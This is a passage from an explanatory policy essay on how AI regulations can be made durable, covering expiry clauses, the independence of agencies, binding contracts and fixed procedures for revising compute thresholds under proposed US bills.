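| Expiry clause | Nothing, since the rule ends by itself | Supporters must win again to keep it |
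| International agreement | Give notice and accept the diplomatic cost | Leaving is cheap if the agreement has no penalties |

A US president can't undo a statute alone. Trump's September order on the term "super intelligence" told agencies what to call AI, but as Arnold & Porter point out, only Congress can change the legal definition. A federal safety law would be hard to repeal because repeal would need as many votes as passage.

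State laws are less secure, because a president who can't repeal one may still be able to make it expensive for the state to keep. Broadband Breakfast's *No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that in December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for certain broadband funds. In May 2026, Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act with a weaker law before any court had ruled on lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department.

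An independent agency can outlast an election if its members have fixed terms and the government can't easily dismiss them. Many countries let independent central banks set interest rates for this reason. But such independence can be fragile. Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners in March 2025, and the agency's chairman now also serves as vice chair of the White House's task force on AI.

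When a rule is part of an international agreement, other governments would also object to changing it. For example, no single EU member state can suspend the AI Act, although the EU's institutions together changed its dates. An agreement without penalties is much weaker. The United States has joined and left the Paris climate agreement twice.

### When an expiry clause helps

Expiry clauses can win support from people who would reject a permanent rule. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), a House draft from June would have overridden state AI laws for three years. Companies would have had one set of rules for that period, and states would have regained their powers afterwards.

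Suppose a legislator thinks a national standard is equally likely to produce a gain of 10 or a loss of 20 each year. A permanent standard would lose 5 a year on average, so the legislator would vote against it. Now suppose the standard expires after three years, by which time everyone knows whether it works, and Congress renews it only if it does. With a discount factor of 0.9, the legislator expects to lose about 14 in the trial period and gain about 36 afterwards, and so votes for it.

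This calculation assumes that Congress will renew a successful rule. If the House, the Senate and the president each had an independent 50% chance of agreeing to any change, they would renew an expiring rule only one time in eight. They would repeal a permanent rule just as rarely, so it would survive seven times in eight. An expiring safety rule is easier to remove because its opponents only have to block its renewal rather than win a vote to repeal it.

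Whether a rule encourages investment depends on how long it is certain to last. If the standard in the opening example were certain to last five years and then end, the facility would be worth $41 million, more than its $40 million cost, so the developer would build it. A standard with a 20% chance of repeal each year also lasts five years on average, but the developer wouldn't build under it. If only three years remained before a fixed expiry, the facility would be worth $27 million. An expiry clause therefore helps only if the term is long enough for developers to recover their costs and the government can't easily end the rule early.

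A short term can also be harmful if it prevents a government from responding to new risks. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) quotes Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, who made this objection to the three-year override: "Three years is a lifetime in AI."

The FRONTIER Act limits the government's power to suspend AI models by making suspension orders expire. A provisional order would end after 45 days. A final order would end after 90 days, and the Commerce Secretary could renew it only by finding again that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Developers might accept this power more readily because no official could suspend a model indefinitely without new findings. But if the Secretary failed to act before an order expired, perhaps because of lobbying, the developer could start using a dangerous model again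 without having fixed it.

### Raising the price or removing the option

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could convince rival states that it would never use powerful AI to threaten their survival. The paper is about promises between states, but its distinction between costly signals and foreclosure guarantees also applies to regulators' promises to companies. A costly signal reveals a government's intentions or gives it more to lose by breaking its promise. A foreclosure guarantee makes the forbidden action extremely difficult or impossible.

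Costly signals may fail for two reasons. First, AI could make a country so powerful that costs which seem large today no longer matter to it. Second, a country's intentions can change, because new people take office or existing leaders change their minds. The repeal of the 2023 order is a domestic example of the second problem.

Most legal commitments only make it harder to change course. Anthropic's draft bill would bar every federal agency except the Commerce Department from suspending a model, but a later Congress could lift that restriction. A government can hardly give up its power to legislate for good, though it can permanently remove some other options. For example, once it publishes an audit report, no successor can make that report secret again.

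A government could instead arrange to lose something if it changed course. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could keep AI chips in another country and use them remotely, so that the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise. A regulator could similarly sign contracts that compensate developers if it abandons a standard within five years. In *United States v. Winstar* (1996), the Supreme Court enforced a promise of this kind, holding the government liable after Congress withdrew accounting rules that regulators had promised to savings banks. But such a contract could make a bad standard expensive to correct.

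### Fixing the procedure instead of the threshold

Kydland and Prescott's case for rules holds even when governments are well informed, but AI regulators don't know which dangerous capabilities will appear next or how long today's tests will remain useful. Suppose the computing power needed for a given capability halves every year. A dangerous model that takes 4 × 10²⁶ operations today would take only 0.5 × 10²⁶ in three years, and a threshold of 10²⁶ would no longer cover it. This is a strong reason to keep thresholds easy to change.

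However, a rule can specify how policy will respond to different circumstances instead of setting a fixed number, and Kydland and Prescott also consider rules of this kind. A law can similarly allow a threshold to change but fix who may change it, on what grounds and with how much notice.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows how regulators could bind themselves. A Commerce Department official would review the thresholds at least every two years and publish the reasons for each decision. Any change would take effect at least 180 days after publication and apply only to later obligations. Developers wouldn't know a future threshold in advance, but they would have about six months to prepare for it once it was published.

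The official could only raise the thresholds, though, which would exempt more developers. If dangerous models came to need less computing power, only Congress could lower the threshold to cover them. The bill is more flexible about what a safety framework must contain, because the official would review those minimum requirements every year and could tighten them.

A fixed procedure also needs people to carry it out. Under the American AI Security Act, the National Security Agency would review models before release, but a developer could release the model anyway if the agency missed its deadline. This would protect developers from indefinite delays, but it would also let a later government weaken the reviews by understaffing the agency, without asking Congress to repeal anything.
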